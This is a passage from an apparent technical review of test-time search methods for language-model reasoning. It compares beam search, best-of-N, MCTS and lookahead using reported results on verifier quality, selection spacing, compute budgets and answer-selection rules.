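Only the verifier in the last row improved with every increase in width on both sets of problems. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Suppose a prefix has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking a valid solution and a 30% chance of repairing a broken one. The new score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84. The verifier can therefore learn from a solution in which a later step repairs a mistake.

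The choice of verifier affected accuracy much more than the number of candidates did. Tripling the number of candidates changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.4 points, while the best and worst verifiers were 18.4 points apart on MATH-500 with 48 candidates. Building the verifier on Qwen3-4B instead of Qwen3-1.7B added 5 to 12 points with 48 candidates for every training method except the one with guessed labels.

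Many of the differences between widths may be due to chance. The generator alone solved 65.8% of MATH-500 in a single attempt. The verifier trained with guessed labels gave results between 64.4% and 68.2%, about what we would expect from scores that carry no information. This spread of almost 4 points roughly indicates how much the other results could vary even if width had no effect.

Search guided by the verifier trained only on human step labels did worse at every width than the generator alone. However, this verifier was much better at finding mistakes in finished solutions than the one trained on final-answer marks, with a ProcessBench F1 of 56.6 against 37.6. This fits the earlier distinction between correctness and value. But the two verifiers were also trained on different solutions, and the human labels were only a fifth of PRM800K, so the type of label may not explain the whole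 difference.

### Keeping more prefixes or comparing more candidates

The effect of widening also depends on whether the search keeps more branches or samples more candidates at each branching point. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) varied the two numbers separately, in a search that branches only where the generator is uncertain how to continue. Increasing the number of kept branches from 2 to 16 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 36.2% to 48.8%. Most of the gain came between 2 and 8, and accuracy had levelled off by 16. Increasing the number of candidates per branching point from 2 to 16 added only 1 to 2 points for the larger models.

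*ThoughtProbe* (2025) also found an early plateau. It guided the small model Phi-1.5 on GSM8K with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Accuracy rose as the search kept more branches and levelled off at around 4 branches. The largest number tried was 6.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) held the amount of generated text constant and varied how strictly the search selects. Their generators were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which write long chains of reasoning, and their verifier was a value model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each step was a block of 4,096 tokens. At every budget, keeping half of the candidates and sampling two continuations from each worked better than any other setting, including keeping only the best candidate.

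With 64 candidates and a four-block response, keeping half the candidates limits the density ratio to 64 × 2³, or 512, while keeping one raises the limit to 64⁴, or about 17 million. Keeping half therefore leaves the value model much less able to shift the outputs towards text that it overrates. It also ends with 32 responses instead of one. Wang and colleagues choose the answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, so some of the advantage of keeping half may come from having enough responses for that vote.

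Making pruning reversible doesn't guarantee that accuracy will keep improving with more search. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which can return to branches it has neglected. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off and then fell slightly as the number of simulations or the search depth increased, even though the search visited more prefixes and generated more text.

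## Experiments that deepen the search

A search can go deeper by selecting more often, by looking further ahead before each selection, or by writing a longer solution. For a 30-step solution, a search that selects after every step makes 30 selections, while one that selects after every fifth step makes 6. Length needs separate treatment because longer solutions usually belong to harder problems. If accuracy falls as solutions get longer, the cause may be the difficulty of the problems rather than the search.

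### Selecting more often

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies g, the number of steps from one selection to the next. After each selection, the generator extends every surviving prefix by g − 1 steps, writing one version of each step. It then writes several versions of the next step, and the verifier ranks the resulting prefixes. With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. Chen and colleagues treat best-of-N as the opposite extreme, in which g is the length of the whole solution.

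A larger g also reduces the computation the search needs. Suppose a solution has 12 steps, 16 prefixes survive each selection and each gets 4 continuations. With g = 1, the generator writes 768 steps and the verifier scores 768 prefixes. With g = 3, the generator writes 384 steps and the verifier scores 256 prefixes. Selection pressure can fall by a much larger factor. By the earlier bound for beam search, the density ratio can reach about 268 million with g = 1, which requires 12 selections, but only 4,096 with g = 3, which requires 4.

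Chen and colleagues therefore compared accuracy at equal amounts of computation. The table shows which spacing worked best on MATH-500 at medium and high budgets. The verifiers are PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series.

| Generator | Verifier | Best g |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork 1.5B | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Skywork 7B | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork 1.5B | 1 |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, selecting at every third step reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computation that ordinary beam search needed to reach 87.5%. When very little computation was available, selecting at every step was often safer.

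Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong generator can write several good steps without help, while a weak one needs frequent correction. Three pairs of models are weak evidence for this, because both the generator and the verifier change between pairs. Skywork's PRMs are also built on Qwen2.5, so Llama's solutions are probably less similar to their training data. That should make frequent selection less useful with Llama, but it helped Llama the most.

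The effect of difficulty is harder to interpret. On the two hardest levels of MATH, the search often had to select at every step or every second step to keep 95% of ordinary beam search's accuracy. AIME problems are harder still, yet all three pairs tended to do better on them with wider spacing at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helps on AIME, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. The second explanation fits Park and colleagues' finding that another PRM was worse calibrated on AIME.

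Chen and colleagues also chose g separately for each budget and difficulty level, using 250 other MATH problems. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. "Separate subtrees" means beam search that divides its prefixes into groups and selects within each group.

| Budget (generations) | Best-of-N | Beam search, g = 1 | Separate subtrees | Chosen g | Computation, relative to beam search |
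|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The lead over separate subtrees is less than one percentage point, and the standard error of a 90% accuracy on 500 problems is 1.3 points, so the saving in computation is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. A developer choosing g this way would also need to know how hard a question is, and ordinary questions don't come with MATH's difficulty labels.

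Frequent selection can be wasteful because a verifier's score often changes little from one step to the next. With a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range.

Wang and colleagues varied the spacing between selections in their value-guided search over long reasoning, where spacing doesn't affect the amount of generated text. They tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, keeping half the candidates each time. Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three budgets, and accuracy declined with shorter blocks. The guided responses averaged about 11,000 tokens, so 4,096-token blocks required about three selections per response, while 16-token blocks would require about 700.

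The value model was useful at the best setting, since accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and left the final vote unchanged. The decline with shorter blocks therefore came from using a helpful verifier more often. This may be because of the added selection pressure, or because two 16-token blocks differ too little for a useful comparison. Mudgal and colleagues also found that shorter blocks generally did worse in their experiment on helpful and harmless replies. The exact optimum in Wang and colleagues' experiment is uncertain, though, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

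### Looking further ahead

Chen and colleagues left lookahead out of their design because Snell and colleagues had found that it did not give the best results. Game researchers have studied the same problem for much longer. A minimax game program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that scores best for their own side.

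In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which searching further ahead led to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*).

An invented game shows how searching deeper can make a program less accurate. Every position is a win or a loss for the player to move, and there are always two moves. In a winning position, exactly one move keeps the win. The program misjudges 10% of the positions it scores, at any depth, and its errors are independent. With a one-move search, a lost position looks won if the program misjudges the result of either move, which happens 19% of the time. A won position looks lost 9% of the time. With a two-move search, both error rates are about 17%. They rise to about 27% at four moves, 36% at six and 43% at eight, compared with 10% when the program scores the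 position without searching.

The example assumes that errors are independent and that neighbouring positions often have opposite values, which is seldom true of real games. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) cites a series of studies that attribute the absence of pathology in real games to the dependence between nearby positions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that pathology was worst when players had many moves, nearby positions had weakly related values and the evaluation could return only a few distinct scores. Some sub-games of chess met these conditions.

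A better evaluation function can stop deeper search from making decisions worse, without any change to the search. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) points out that minimax with a learned or hand-written evaluation computes the minimax of estimates, which is different from estimating the true minimax value. In a board-splitting game that had shown this pathology, an evaluation function designed to correct the flaw removed it.

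#### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether MCTS has the same weakness. They built artificial games in which a parameter, the critical rate, sets the chance that a move other than the designated best one loses a winning position. They ran the UCT version of MCTS with 10 to 100,000 iterations on 500 games per setting. To make the evaluation errors realistic, they drew the scores from those the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

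When every such move was fatal, more search eventually led to worse decisions in all the main experiments, regardless of the number of moves or the exploration constant C. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves and a large C, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. The extreme case is plausible for games, since 40–50% of the sampled chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9.

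They also proved that even a perfect evaluation can't prevent the failure if C is large enough. UCT then explores all branches evenly, and the proportion of winning positions deep inside a good branch approaches the proportion inside a bad one. Because UCT averages the scores in each branch, the two branches start to look the same. The theorem requires C to be about 330 for a search of 100 positions, compared with the usual √2, but in the experiments much smaller values were often enough to cause the failure.

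Reasoning has no opponent, and later steps can repair many mistakes, so its critical rate may be lower than in these games. But pathology can occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program searches a limited distance ahead for a route on a map. Earlier work also found it in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game for one player. Researchers disagree about how to prevent it there, with one study finding that consistent estimates that never overstate the remaining distance do so, and another finding that pessimistic estimates do.

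#### Learned values in Atari games

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, tested lookahead with a learned value function, which is closer to how verifiers work. They added a tree search to Rainbow agents already trained on Atari games. The search tries every sequence of d actions in an emulator, scores each sequence by its total reward plus the learned value of its final state, and takes the first action of the best one. The emulator gives exact future states and rewards, so only the learned values can be wrong.

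In many of the games, the agent scored lower with this search than without it, sometimes as low as random play. Looking one action ahead caused the largest drop. Looking further ahead lowered scores less, because exact rewards made up more of each total and the discount on future rewards reduced the weight of the learned value.

One frame from Breakout, a game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, shows the error. The ball is falling to the left, and the agent's own values correctly favour moving left. During training, the agent nearly always moved left in such positions, so it learned accurately that the resulting state was dangerous. It had rarely seen the states that follow the other actions, and it overrated them. The one-step search compared the values of the resulting states and moved right.

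Such disagreements were common. The agent and its one-step search chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite, where performance fell most. Hallak and colleagues measured how much each action's value changed after the emulator carried out the action, a sign of how reliable the value is. Values for actions the agent would not have chosen changed 1.5 times as much as values for those it would have chosen in Breakout, and twice as much in Frostbite.

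Their analysis assumes normally distributed errors, with standard deviation σₒ after the agent's preferred action and a larger σₑ after the others. If there are A actions and the search looks d actions ahead, taking the maximum gives the other actions an unearned advantage of about

√(2 log A) × ( σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1) ) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2,

before the discount on future rewards. For two actions ahead, the ratios above give an advantage of 1.6σₒ in Breakout, which has 4 actions, and 3.9σₒ in Frostbite, which has 18. As in the earlier example with unequal errors, the more variable group wins too often even though the errors average zero.

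The correction subtracts this advantage from every sequence that starts with an action the agent would not have chosen. It needs no further training, since the search can estimate both error sizes from the first level of its tree. With the correction, scores rose steadily in every game as the search looked further ahead. Looking four actions ahead more than doubled the original agent's score in several games and multiplied it by about five in BeamRider. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because Hallak and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values for it. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did as well as the corrected one.

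Agents that trained with tree search from the start did not need the correction, presumably because their value functions had learned from the states the search visits. After two days of training, the score in Asteroids rose from 2,093 with one action of lookahead to 17,929 with four. The trend was less regular in other games. In Breakout, the score was 581 with two actions, 420 with three and 620 with four.

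Atari suits lookahead because the games give real rewards during play. On a math problem, lookahead that stops before the final answer only replaces one learned estimate with another.

### Writing a longer solution

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied PRM-guided beam search in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, applying it to the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer. The search did not consistently beat methods that use no PRM. They attribute this to the quality of the steps, which on average either rose to a peak and then fell, or declined from the start. To address this, they convert the PRM's scores into local z-scores (distances from an average in standard deviations) and stop the search when these indicate that quality has peaked. This did better than both standard PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM on several math benchmarks and with models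 of several sizes.

Halting the search shortens the reasoning and reduces the number of selections, and the benefit could come from either change. An experiment could separate them by ending selection at the peak but letting the generator continue without it.

The verifier may also limit the gains from search. Wang and colleagues tested search on four sets of contest problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the generator and a budget of 256 responses. Search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 40.2%, barely above the 39.7% from a majority vote. They suspect that the generator's long chains were too unlike the PRM's training data.

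Average step quality can decline as chains get longer, even if no single chain gets worse. Easy problems tend to finish early, as *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) notes, so the chains still running late are mostly for hard ones. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and take 10 steps, each with a 95% chance of being good. The rest take 30 steps, each with a 70% chance. Average step quality is 85% up to step 10 and 70% afterwards, even though it is constant within each chain.

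Whether stopping helps depends on two probabilities at the same point in the same chain. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* calls them the commitment, which is the chance of a right answer if the model stops now, and the verdict, which is the chance if it continues. If two chains both have a verdict of 60% but their commitments are 80% and 20%, stopping helps the first and harms the second. Most value estimates used in search predict the verdict, so even a perfect one would give both chains the same score.

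Selection can also change response length. Wang and colleagues trained their value model to treat unfinished responses as failures, and guided responses were 12% shorter on average than unguided ones. Up to half of the unguided responses hit the length limit before finishing, so some of the benefit of search may come from choosing responses that finish within the limit.

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measures how far into a reasoning chain a correct answer first appears, as a share of its total steps. If the answer first appears at step 12 of 30, the ratio is 0.4. More capable models, such as Qwen3-8B, did not do substantially better on this measure than a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The ratio probably overstates how many steps a model could skip, because an answer can first appear as a guess that later steps confirm.

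Some reasoning chains reach a right answer and then lose it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) interrupted chains at random points and sampled answers from there, with up to 512 continuations per chain. The chance of a right answer sometimes fell as reasoning continued, by more than sampling noise could explain. The study also tested ten stopping methods with five reasoning models on eight tasks. Many performed far worse than an ideal rule that always picks the best of the tested stopping points, and they did especially badly on code and factual questions.

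## Experiments that compare choosing at each step with choosing once

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether choosing at each step gives more right answers than choosing once with the same computation. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the verifiers, question difficulty and how experimenters count computation.

### Budget and difficulty

In August 2024, Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N, which chooses once, with beam search, which chooses at each step, on 500 MATH questions. They generated solutions with Google's PaLM 2-S*, using budgets ranging from 4 to 256 generations. A generation is a complete solution in best-of-N and one of the candidates compared at each step in beam search, so equal budgets produce roughly equal amounts of text. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores.

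Averaged over all questions, beam search did significantly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. The results varied with question difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by having the generator attempt each question 2,048 times. They then divided the questions into five equal groups by difficulty. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

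In this comparison, beam search kept one candidate in four at every budget, so selection at each step did not become stricter as the budget grew. The larger pool may still have hurt results, because it is more likely to include a prefix that the verifier greatly overrates, whose continuations then fill the beam. Easy questions also leave little room for improvement, because most samples are already correct.

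Some of the search's outputs looked like verifier exploitation. These included solutions that ended with repetitive steps that added no information, and solutions of only one or two steps. Repeating a correct step introduces no new mistake, and a very short solution has few steps where the verifier could find one.

Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues suggest that it exploits the verifier most strongly. But the budget also includes the extra samples used to look ahead, so a search that looks three steps ahead on a budget of 256 can compare only 64 candidates at a time. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of candidates would show whether looking ahead makes the choice itself better or worse.

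Snell and colleagues picked the best method for each level of question difficulty and nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generations instead of 64. This figure excludes the computation needed to measure difficulty. Even the version that needs no answer key averages the verifier's scores over 2,048 solutions per question, which is 32 times as many as the 64 generations in that example.

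### A test on 23 sets of problems

Cinquin and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025 with a newer generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a verifier from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Best-of-8 returned the solution whose last step scored highest. Beam search kept 4 prefixes and sampled 6 continuations of each. The table shows accuracy averaged over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 | Tokens generated (millions) |
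|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 82 |
| Step-level best-of-6 | 71.6% | 0.043 | 56 |
| Step-level best-of-20 | 71.2% | 0.039 | 187 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.189 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 0.987 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 652 |

No search method had a higher average than best-of-8, although most of them generated far more text. Beam search generated as much as best-of-20 would have, and MCTS as much as best-of-87. Joo and Klabjan cite this experiment among several in which PRM-guided search did worse than selecting once.

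At the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), step-level best-of-n was slightly worse than best-of-8, while beam search and MCTS were not clearly different from best-of-8. However, p-values near 0.04 are weak evidence when a paper tests more than a dozen methods. The 72.7% is also the best result from six ways of combining the step scores, and the other five ranged from 67.6% to 72.2%.

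Going from 6 to 20 candidate steps more than tripled the amount of text without raising accuracy, although comparing more steps should help if the verifier ranks them well. Cinquin and colleagues also designed an adaptive search that keeps sampling a step until the expected improvement in the top score no longer justifies another sample. Its best accuracy was 71.4%. Coverage with 8 independent samples was 79.8%, so right answers were often available, and the verifier's ranking probably limited these searches more than the supply of candidates did.

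The average for MCTS is misleading because of one low score. On science and mathematics questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, MCTS scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. This looks more like a fault in the run than a weakness of the method. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, but MCTS used 11 times as many tokens.

Small sets also have a large influence on the overall average, because every set counts equally. The scores on one Chinese exam set are all multiples of 7.1%, so it seems to have only 14 questions. One question there moves the average by 0.3 points, more than a third of the gap between best-of-8 and beam search.

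Search did better on the hardest problems, the 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025, where best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and MCTS 15. The eight independent samples contained a right answer to only 13, so even a perfect choice among them would have solved fewer problems than either search. The numbers are small, and a second version of beam search, which ranked prefixes by their latest score instead of their cumulative score, solved only 11. But the pattern fits what Snell and colleagues found, that search helps most when the generator seldom succeeds alone. In work by He and colleagues, beam search that ranks prefixes by likelihood also did better than best-of-N on hard problems.

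Greedy best-first search failed mainly because it reached the end of a solution only 52.7% of the time. Short prefixes contain fewer steps that could be wrong, so they may keep scoring higher than longer ones, causing the search to return to early steps.

#### Scores for early steps

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to unreliable scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between an unfinished solution's score and the correctness of its final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on unfamiliar problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the verifier's training problems.

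Part of the decline would occur even with a perfect verifier, because an early prefix does not determine the outcome. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to a right answer 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Exact value estimates would correlate with the outcome at only 0.4. The complete solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so the figure for ten steps before the end also comes from longer-than-average solutions, which tend to be for harder problems.

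The ranking of the methods gives some independent support. The version of MCTS in this experiment used only scores for complete solutions and had the best average rank among the tree searches. Step-level best-of-n, which depends entirely on prefix scores, ranked lower.

### Which verifiers and generators favour search

Other experiments found clear gains from search with some PRMs. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven PRMs. On MATH-500, search did better than best-of-N when it used PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-N usually did better. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the generator, search with those PRMs did even worse than a majority vote.

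Cinquin and colleagues used one of the same Qwen PRMs and found no gain, so the verifier can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments also differ in generators, budgets and problem sets, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

Liu and colleagues found that the better method also depended on the generator's size, with small generators gaining more from search and large ones from best-of-N. For generators with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For those with 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for some of the generators. The last column reports what they call compute-optimal scaling, which adapts the method to the generator, verifier and problem.

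| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The last column mixes search with best-of-N, so it shows how much a verifier can add, not how far search leads best-of-N. Liu and colleagues argue that size has an effect because a strong generator doesn't need help with each step. The verifier's strength relative to the generator may also matter. A verifier built on a 7B model can probably detect many mistakes of a 0.5B generator, but it may make the same mistakes as a 72B one.

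The 1B model in the paper's title beat the 405B model on only one of two tests, and only narrowly. With a budget of 512 generations, Llama-3.2-1B reached 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B, a difference of four problems. On AIME 2024, the larger model led by 23.3% to 10.0%. Llama-3.2-3B beat the 405B model on both tests, with 75.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME 2024.

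*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent advantage for search. They trained PRMs on filtered step labels and compared four methods on MATH-500 and problems from PRM800K. As the number of generations per question grew, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. The paper presents these results as curves without error estimates. On the full MATH set, Cinquin and colleagues also found MCTS the most accurate (89.1%), but best-of-8 (88.2%) scored higher than beam search (86.8%).

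Researchers also tend to test different methods on different kinds of generator, which makes results harder to compare across papers. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) notes that they often apply MCTS with light guidance to instruction-tuned models, and broad sampling to base models, which have had no such tuning. Base models have a much larger gap between coverage and single-attempt accuracy. The paper predicts that deep search over base models' varied outputs needs a strong external verifier.

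#### Matching the verifier to the generator

Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions come from a version of GPT-4. Even best-of-N easily exploited it, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from GPT-4's. They then trained their own PRM on continuations sampled from PaLM 2, so their search used a verifier suited to its generator, which an off-the-shelf PRM may not be.

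One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how much the verifier can affect the outcome. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the steps in two searches, each guided by a different RLHFlow PRM. The two PRMs were trained on different solutions. In the first search, the generator wrongly wrote that the digits of 220 add up to 6, multiplied 220 by 3 and answered 660, which breaks the rule about digits. The PRM gave the multiplication step 0.87 and the final answer 0.81. In the second search, the generator tried several numbers and reached the right answer, 2220, which the other PRM also scored 0.81.

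The first search used 890 tokens and the second 2,419. Across Liu and colleagues' experiments, searches with the second PRM produced nearly twice as much text as searches with the first for the same nominal budget. The second PRM was trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333 tokens compared with 237 for the first. A PRM may therefore favour solutions of the length it was trained on, whether or not that length suits the generator or the problem.

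Training a PRM on a different kind of task does less harm in some experiments where it selects only once. Chen, Wang and colleagues used best-of-N to choose among programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, a PRM trained on mathematics raised accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0%, while one trained on code raised it to 84.2%. The test doesn't show whether the mathematics PRM could also guide the writing of a program step by step.

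### Stronger generators and open-ended tasks

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Wider beams either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam held more than two prefixes.

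However, these searches ranked prefixes by the model's own probability rather than by a PRM's score. Dalal and colleagues found that the same beam search could lose accuracy with this kind of score and gain it with a PRM. The results from the larger models therefore show that the old problem from machine translation also occurs in reasoning, but they do not test search with a learned verifier.

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned verifier with recent reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B. Its system, Gambit, keeps a fixed number of reasoning chains running. At regular intervals, it stops the few with the lowest average scores and replaces them with new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A new branch must reach a minimum length before it can branch, because early scores are noisy. Gambit chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the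 scores.

Gambit used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling. Compared with methods that stop weak chains without replacing them, it was up to 6.7 percentage points more accurate on the 2024 problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. The gain on AIME 2025 was up to 3.3 points, or one problem, so the evidence for the token saving is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

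One of Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests shows why replacing chains can help. They paused 64 chains midway through a hard AIME problem, chose the highest-scoring one and sampled 64 continuations from it. Of these, 87.5% were right, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts. They picked this problem as an illustration and warn that committing to one prefix can also lead to confident wrong answers. In an earlier design, memory shortages made the system repeatedly refill its empty places from the top one or two chains, which made the solutions worse.

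Gambit differs from the less successful searches in three ways. Its scorer reads the generator's internal activations, the search discards only a few chains at a time, and it ends with many solutions to vote on. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

Few comparisons cover tasks without a single right answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored partial responses from 0 to 100 on their potential to become good complete ones. Best-of-N improved steadily with more samples. Beam search improved when candidates increased from 4 to 20 and kept prefixes from 1 to 5. But with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, beam search did worse than generating a single answer, especially at the smaller budgets.

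### What counts as an equal budget

Two searches with the same nominal budget can do very different amounts of work. Suppose every solution has 10 steps of 50 tokens. The table compares four methods whose budget might be reported as 16. In each iteration, MCTS samples 8 candidates for the next step, continues one to the end and scores the result.

| Method | Tokens generated | Longest sequence of tokens | Verifier scores needed |
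|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 500 | 16 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 8,000 | 500 | 160 |
| The same with 3 steps of lookahead | 27,200 | 1,700 | 160 |
| MCTS, 16 iterations | up to 13,600 | up to 8,000 | 16 |

Snell and colleagues would count the lookahead search as generating 64 solutions, or 32,000 tokens. This is a slight overestimate, because fewer than three steps remain to look ahead near the end of a solution.

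The third column gives what Agarwal and colleagues call sequential tokens, which a model must write one after another. Their number sets the shortest possible running time, while the total number of tokens measures the computation. Best-of-N and beam search can write many candidates at once, but each iteration of ordinary MCTS depends on the scores from the one before. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) therefore describes MCTS as efficient but slow, and beam search as fast but wasteful.

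In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of MCTS and best-of-N depended on whether they compared the methods by number of generations or by running time. MCTS led when they counted generations. When they measured running time, best-of-N led in short runs, and MCTS overtook it only when both ran longer.

However, independent sampling can be slow when long reasoning chains fill a processor's memory, which delays the generation of new text. When Yang and colleagues ran 256 chains on one HMMT problem, these delays roughly tripled the running time of independent sampling but added only about 10% to Gambit's.

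A fixed token budget can put some settings at a disadvantage. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens for each Level 5 problem in MATH-500. At these budgets, beam search solved 32.8%, 53.7% and 59.7% of the problems, and a version of MCTS that accounts for the remaining budget solved 66.2%, 69.9% and 71.1%.

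The beam search kept 5 prefixes and sampled 10 continuations of each, or 50 candidates per step. If each continuation takes 50 tokens, a step uses 2,500 tokens, so a budget of 10,000 tokens allows only 4 steps and 30,000 allows 12. Many searches may have run out of tokens before they finished. A narrower beam could have done better at the smallest budget, so the experiment doesn't show that beam search in general is this much weaker.

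Counting only generated text leaves out the verifier's computation. A PRM can score all the steps of a finished solution in one pass, but a beam search has to stop at every step for new scores. If the verifier in the table's beam search reprocesses each whole prefix, it processes 44,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for best-of-16. Storing earlier computations avoids most of this repetition but takes memory.

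The verifier's size matters even more, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A 72B verifier uses about ten times as much computation as a 7B one to read the same text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7B PRM and 91.0% with a 72B PRM. If we measure computation by the number of generations, these two systems appear to use the same amount.

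### How the final answer is chosen

The rule for choosing among finished solutions can change accuracy more than the choice between search and best-of-N does. Liu and colleagues applied several rules on MATH-500, scoring each solution by the lowest, last or average score of its steps.

| Final choice | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| Highest score, lowest step | 83.0% | 87.4% |
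| Highest score, last step | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Highest score, average step | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Weighted vote, last step | 87.0% | 87.6% |

The best and worst rules differ by 4.0 points with the Skywork PRM but by only 0.4 with the Qwen PRM. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the filtering of the Qwen PRM's training labels, which makes that PRM's high scores more likely to be right.

Voting among finished solutions protects against a single overrated solution, but only if the solutions don't all contain the same mistake. Voting is therefore more useful for independent samples than for the final solutions of a beam search, which can share earlier steps. Step-level best-of-n produces one solution per run, so the developer has to run it several times to take a vote.

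Differences in this rule for choosing the final solution can therefore look like differences between search methods. Snell and colleagues used a weighted vote for both beam search and best-of-N, while Cinquin and colleagues chose the single best-scoring solution in their main best-of-8 result. Yu, Li and Wang avoided the problem by comparing coverage. Reporting both coverage and accuracy, with the same final rule for every method, would separate pruning errors from errors in the final choice.

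## Experiments that change the selection rule

If search does harm because it relies too much on the verifier's scores, a rule that relies on them less should do better with the same verifier. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test such rules, which keep a few lower-scoring prefixes, let the search backtrack, or check how reliable a score is before acting on it.

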